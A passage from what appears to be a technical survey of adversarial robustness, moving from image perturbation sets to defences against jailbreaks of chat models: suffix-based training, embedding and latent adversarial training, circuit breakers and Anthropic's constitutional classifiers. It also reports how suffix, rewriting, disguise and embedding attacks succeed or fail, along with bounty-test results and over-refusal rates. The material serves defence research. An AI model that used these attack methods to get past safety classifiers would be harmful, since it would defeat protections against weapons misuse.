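Some attacks are easy to see but don't arouse suspicion. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, therefore allow much larger changes to an image's background than to its foreground. For one defence, they used an l_2 radius of 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background. Their attack can also include a term to discourage changes that would draw a viewer's attention to the background.

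The same perturbation can be acceptable in one part of an image and not in another. In one photograph of bears, changes of up to 40/255 in the background leave the animals recognisable, while changes of the same size to the bears make the picture ambiguous. A single radius for the whole image can't represent this difference.

The defender needs a foreground mask for every training image, from a segmentation program or a model of where people look, but needs no masks at prediction. Tong and colleagues consider this an advantage over defences that remove or blur the background at prediction, because an attacker could target the program that finds the background.

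### Sets learned from examples

Changes in lighting or weather have no simple formula, but a defender may be able to collect examples of them. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), Wong and Kolter learn the perturbation set from pairs of images, each with an original x and an altered version x′ of the same scene.

They use a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. During training, an encoder turns each pair into a short list of numbers z that describes the change. A generator g then tries to rebuild x′ from x and z. A penalty keeps the codes z close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that most of them are near zero. After training, the perturbation set is

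U(x) = { g(x, z) : ‖z‖_2 ≤ ε }.

The set is a ball in the space of codes, even though it may have a complicated shape in the space of images. An attack can therefore use projected gradient descent on z, and adversarial training needs no other change.

Wong and Kolter learned one such set from common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the lowest of the three robust accuracies they report.

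| Training | Accuracy without attack | Lowest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 94.6% | 55.6% |
| Random examples from the learned set | 94.5% | 43.4% |
| l_infinity adversarial training | 89.7% | 23.6% |
| l_2 adversarial training | 90.8% | 20.6% |

Training on the learned set helped without the usual large loss of ordinary accuracy. But the attacks in this test also came from the learned set, which gives the first two networks an advantage. The comparison shows the value of training on the set used in the test, and the l_p networks might well do better than the first two against attacks from the l_p balls they were trained on.

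Image pairs are easy to make when a program can produce the change, as with blur or noise. For real lighting, someone has to photograph the same scene under different lights. For snow, the camera and every object would have to stay in place while the weather changed.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), by Robey, Hassani and Pappas, gives a more general version of this approach. A model of natural variation G(x, δ) changes an image x according to a parameter δ, which might set the amount of snow. Training then minimises the average of

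max over δ of L(f_θ(G(x, δ)), y).

The defender can write G by hand if the change is well understood, or learn it from data. For example, an image-translation network can learn it from two unpaired collections, such as photographs with snow and photographs without. Without pairs of images of the same scene, the network has less information about what has to stay the same. If most snowy photographs show mountains, the learned change may add mountains along with the snow.

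*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) also tests whether a model of how data varies, learned on one dataset, can be used on another. If so, a defender could avoid collecting new examples for every task. The approach still requires an accurate model of the variation, as *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* acknowledges.

A learned set can be wrong in several ways:

- It may omit real changes that were rare or absent in the examples, so the network has no training against them.
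- It may include images whose true label has changed. If the generator blurs a 7 until it looks like a 1, training will still force the network to call it a 7.
- The generator may copy real changes only roughly. A network can then withstand the generated snow but fail on real snow.

An evaluation that uses the same generator will miss the first and third of these errors. To detect them, the defender needs real altered images from a separate source. Even those images cover only changes that occurred naturally or that the collector made, while an attacker can search for changes that no collection contains.

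### Adding sets as attacks appear

A defender can also wait for a new attack and then fine-tune the network against it, an approach called continual robust training. Its main difficulty is forgetting, as Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiments show. The table shows how two kinds of fine-tuning, each for three epochs, changed their large CIFAR-10 network.

| Network | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
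| Trained on l_infinity | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
| Then fine-tuned on l_1 only | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| Then fine-tuned with E-AT on l_1 and l_infinity | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% |

Fine-tuning on the new attack alone removed almost half of the network's l_infinity robustness. Continuing to train on the old attack as well preserved much more of it, but sacrificed some l_1 robustness. A defender who wants to avoid forgetting therefore has to keep the old attack programs and use them in every update. If each batch uses one attack, adding attacks does not lengthen an epoch, but each attack gets a smaller share of the training.

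Regularised continual robust training, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2025, penalises how far attacks move the network's outputs. As with variation regularisation, keeping the outputs close together limits how much the loss can differ between an old attack and a new one. This limit is loose if an attack can still move the outputs a long way.

Updating takes far less time than training from scratch, but it can still take hours. For the network in the table, an epoch with additional training images took over 10,000 seconds, so three epochs took more than eight hours. One epoch of E-AT on ImageNet took about 13.5 hours.

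The learner for live attackers has a bound on the total number of successful attacks, partly because it never discards what it learned from an earlier mistake. Fine-tuning a neural network has no comparable guarantee, so an old attack could work again after each update.

### What the defender still has to specify

None of these methods needs the perturbation set at prediction, but all of them need some description of it for training.

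| Method | What the defender has to supply |
|---|---|
| Max, avg and MSD | Every set, with its radius and an attack program |
| E-AT | The l_1 and l_infinity radii, which also determine the l_2 radius it can be expected to cover |
| Generalist++ | A norm and radius for each specialist, the weights for merging them, and when to restart them |
| PAT | The network that measures similarity, and a maximum distance |
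| Foreground and background limits | A radius for each region, and a mask for every training image |
| Wong and Kolter's learned sets | Pairs of original and altered images, and a radius for the codes |
| Model-based training | A model of the change or data from which to learn one, and the range of its parameter |
| Continual robust training | An attack program for each new attack, and the programs for the old ones |

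Continual training requires the least foresight, because the defender can add a perturbation set after seeing an attack from it. But someone first has to notice the attack, and turning a few captured examples into an attack program means guessing what else the attacker could have done. The attack keeps working until the updated network is deployed.

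## Language models, where the set of attacks has no formula

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets an answer anyway. In the terms used for images, x is a harmful request, the correct label is a refusal, and U(x) contains every prompt that asks for the same thing. An attacker can reword the request, translate it or spread it over several turns of conversation, and nobody has a formula that describes all the resulting prompts.

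### Why distance between texts doesn't help

A perturbation ball needs a distance that is small when two inputs have the same meaning and large when they don't. The number of changed words doesn't have this property. To adapt an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), deleting one word turns a request for a mustard gas recipe into a request for a mustard recipe, while translating the original request into French changes every word but not what the user wants. A ball large enough to contain the translation would also contain the harmless request, so the robust error would count a helpful answer about mustard as a mistake.

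Some narrower sets do have a formula. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) defines the suffix set as all prompts made by adding m tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of x. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and m = 20, the set has about 10^90 members, but it doesn't include any rewordings of x itself.

Errors are also harder to recognise than in image classification. A request has many possible harmful answers, so evaluators usually have another language model judge whether an attack succeeded, and these judges make mistakes. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) estimated from manual checks that in some cases most of the answers its judge counted as successful attacks were false positives.

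Developers have tried four kinds of defence, which differ in what the developer has to specify.

| Defence | What the developer specifies | Does this describe changes to the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack strings | A program that searches for suffixes | Yes, one kind |
| Training on altered embeddings or activations | A norm, a radius and the layers to alter | No, it describes changes inside the model |
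| Circuit breakers | Examples of harmful output | No |
| Classifiers trained from written rules | Permitted and restricted subjects | Only through examples in the training data |

### Training on attack strings

R2D2 is an adversarial training method published in 2024 with HarmBench, a suite of harmful requests and attacks for testing language models. For each harmful request x, the training data contain a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ. An attack program searches for a suffix δ that makes ŷ as likely as possible. Training then minimises

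−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ),

where x + δ is the request followed by the suffix. This makes the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely. A third term rewards normal answers to harmless prompts, because the model could otherwise reduce its loss by refusing everything.

The search is slow because the program can't move gradually from one token to another. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, finding one suffix takes 2,570 passes through the model, and all of R2D2's training takes about 166 million.

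R2D2 works well against the attack used in training but much less well against others. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that suffix attacks succeeded on 7.8% of harmful requests, while PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request, succeeded on 59.9%. The model also complied with 16.5% of harmful requests without an attack, about twice the rate for requests with a suffix. It may therefore have partly learned to refuse prompts that end in a strange string.

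Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 had also learned to refuse requests partly because of their grammar. They wrote 40 harmless requests in the commanding style of the harmful training examples, and the model answered only 17. For example, it refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked politely.

### A ball around each embedding

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Xhonneux and colleagues kept the objective above but replaced the suffix with small changes to these embeddings. For a prompt of n tokens with embeddings E(v₁), ..., E(vₙ), the attack program can use any

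E(v₁) + δ₁, ..., E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖_2 ≤ ε for every i.

The perturbation set is therefore an l_2 ball again, but now inside the model. The program can search it by following gradients, as it would for an image, in only 20 passes per example. Training takes between 230,000 and 550,000 passes in total, at least 299 times fewer than R2D2.

This set contains no suffix attacks, because the number of tokens is fixed. It probably also contains few other prompts with the same number of tokens. For the models with seven billion parameters, ε was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are 141% of that length apart, so a ball of radius ε around one would fall far short of the other. The source set and the attacker's set may therefore share almost nothing except the original prompt, and any protection against real attacks has to come from transfer.

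The table shows how much transfer Xhonneux and colleagues measured. AutoDAN is another program that writes jailbreaks. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Suffix attack | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, trained on embeddings | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
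| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on embeddings | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, trained on embeddings | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, trained on embeddings with a preference loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The preference loss in the last row compares the trained model's probabilities with those of the original model, which discourages it from refusing everything.

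Transfer to suffix attacks and AutoDAN was strong in every case, but transfer to PAIR ranged from complete to none. Each attack rate comes from 40 requests, so even 0% is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. The harmless requests may also exaggerate the difference between Zephyr and R2D2. On 5,700 exam questions in chat format, R2D2 refused 308 and the embedding-trained Zephyr refused 217.

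The altered embeddings seem to be responsible for the robustness. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained without them, the success rate of suffix attacks changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. But when they removed the limit ε at test time, the embedding attack broke every model.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified attention model that learns a task from examples in its prompt. During training, the adversary moves the embeddings of these examples within a fixed radius, whereas in the attack it changes the last few examples themselves. The theory helps explain why training on perturbed embeddings can help against changes to the prompt, although a real chat model is far more complicated.

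Training on suffixes may also protect against longer ones. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result that the covered length grows with the square of the training length. Ignoring constants, training on 10-token suffixes would then protect against suffixes of about 100 tokens. This result doesn't cover rewording. The same paper describes MixAT, which adds some attack strings to embedding training without making it much slower.

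### Changes to hidden activations

Latent adversarial training makes the changes deeper in the network. If f computes the activations at some layer and g computes the output from them, training minimises the average of

max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use the ball only for training and don't expect an attacker to have access to these activations. They hope that a small change to them can trigger failures that would be hard to find by searching through inputs. Some points in the ball correspond to no possible input.

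The radius is even harder to justify in a hidden layer than it is for images, because pixels share a scale, while one hidden unit may vary far more than another. Casper and colleagues adjusted the distance to account for this and saw no clear difference. They chose the layer by comparing results, and tried several radii.

They tested their ImageNet networks against 18 attacks from the suite by Kaufmann and colleagues, none of which they had used in training. For each method, they plotted the best combinations of ordinary and robust accuracy and measured the area under the curve. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than training on altered images did. For a classifier of violent text, the advantage over embedding training was only 1.1%. The method was therefore most clearly successful on images, where defenders can already describe many attacks.

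For language models, Sheshadri and colleagues changed the adversary's goal from making the safe answer less likely to making a particular harmful answer likely. The adversary alters activations in four layers at once, each with its own l_2 limit, and only at the positions of the prompt.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined this method with embedding training and ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B. The attack that had worked best on the original model succeeded 48.8% of the time before training, 13.5% after refusal training alone and 6.8% after the combination. Success rates for the other five attacks fell to between 0% and 3.3%. Because the combination included embedding training, these results don't show how much the hidden layers contributed beyond the embeddings. The combination also reduced the model's score on a multiple-choice exam from 63.8% to 61.3%, and they could still jailbreak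 the model by hand.

### Circuit breakers

Another approach is to specify the outputs a model must not produce, rather than the changes an attacker might make. Zou and colleagues argue that a developer doesn't need to identify every prompt that could lead to a harmful answer if the training data cover the harmful answers well enough. Their method, circuit breaking, changes the internal activations that accompany harmful text so that the model can't continue writing it.

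It uses a frozen copy of the original model and works as follows:

1. For harmful text, the program compares the activations r of the original model with the activations r′ of the model in training. The loss is max(0, cos(r, r′)), where cos is the cosine of the angle between them.
2. For harmless text, the loss is the l_2 distance between the two models' activations.
3. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. At the start all the weight is on the harmful text, and by the end the two weights are equal.

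Suppose the original activations for a piece of harmful text are (3, 4). If the new activations are (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is high. If they are (−4, 3), they are at right angles to the original ones, so the cosine is 0 and the loss is at its minimum.

The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against versions of Mistral-7B. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversation out of 10.

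| Training | Suffix attack | PAIR | Average of ten tests | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 88.7% | 69.5% | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| R2D2 | 7.8% | 59.9% | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 23.3% | 9.8% | 7.53 |

R2D2 is slightly better against the attack it trained on, but circuit breakers are better on average and preserve more of the model's usefulness. The average includes one test without an attack, and an attacker who can choose the method would succeed more often than the average. The attacks weren't entirely new to the developers, who chose their training settings using attack examples from a separate part of HarmBench.

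*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later reported a 100% success rate for an improved attack on the embeddings, compared with the 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama-3 that Zou and colleagues had reported. The original evaluation was therefore too weak to support the claim about embedding attacks. The improved attack requires access to the model's internals, so the result doesn't show that someone who can only type prompts would do equally well.

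### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, puts separate classifiers around the language model. The developer starts with a "constitution", which in this case is a list of permitted and restricted subjects. For chemical weapons, for example, explaining school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the rules become a defence:

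1. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every subject on the list.
2. Programs translate and paraphrase these texts or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents further attacks.
3. The developers train one classifier on prompts and another on answers, together with a large collection of harmless text.
4. In use, the input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate is too high.

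The written rules don't define a perturbation set, but the second step supplies examples of one. As with sets learned from pairs of images, the examples may omit changes an attacker will use. Sharma and colleagues checked for this with 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from methods left out of the rewriting step. In automated tests that included such attempts, the classifiers and the model together blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone.

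Unlike circuit breakers, this defence adds computation to every conversation. The version used in the automated tests required 23.7% more computation and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic. An earlier prototype refused about 44%, which made it unusable as a product.

People had spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking that prototype. Sharma and colleagues told them how the system worked, gave them ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Since the prototype refused almost half of ordinary traffic, this test provides little evidence about the later version.

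Anthropic tested a more practical system in public in February 2025. Over seven days, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

During the public test, Simon Willison objected on his blog to this focus on universal jailbreaks, because a method that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues defend the focus by pointing out that making a weapon takes many steps. Their best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. But the steps may not be independent, and an attacker can try several methods on each one. Willison's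 objection is stronger still where a single answer is enough to do harm.

### Later versions and attackers who adapt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could disguise a request so that the input classifier missed it, and they could obtain answers that looked harmless to an output classifier that had no access to the prompt. The new "exchange classifier" therefore processes the answer together with the prompt.

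To reduce computation, the final version first applies a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses activations the language model has already computed. This version sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. The table compares the versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

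| Version | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Classifier computation, earlier design = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

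The reduction in compute is large and well supported, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, although their own measurement of the earlier design is 0.073%. Two intermediate versions also refuse less than the final one.

The evidence that the final version is more robust is also weak. If vulnerabilities were as common in it as in the earlier design, 198,000 independent queries would reveal 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The tests differed in other ways too, such as which language model the classifiers protected.

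Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. For the final version, 1,736 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, but more determined attackers might find one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

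Some of these methods disguise a request so heavily that they can also make the model's answers worse. On difficult science questions, Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with another. The difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that harm the answers less. An l_p attacker doesn't face this trade-off, because any perturbation in the ball that changes the label is a complete success.

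A company that runs its own model can also respond after an attack. Anthropic says it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers when it discovers a vulnerability. The training data come from written rules, so the developers can add a new subject by editing the rules and generating more examples. The public test in 2025 didn't measure how well such updates work, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.
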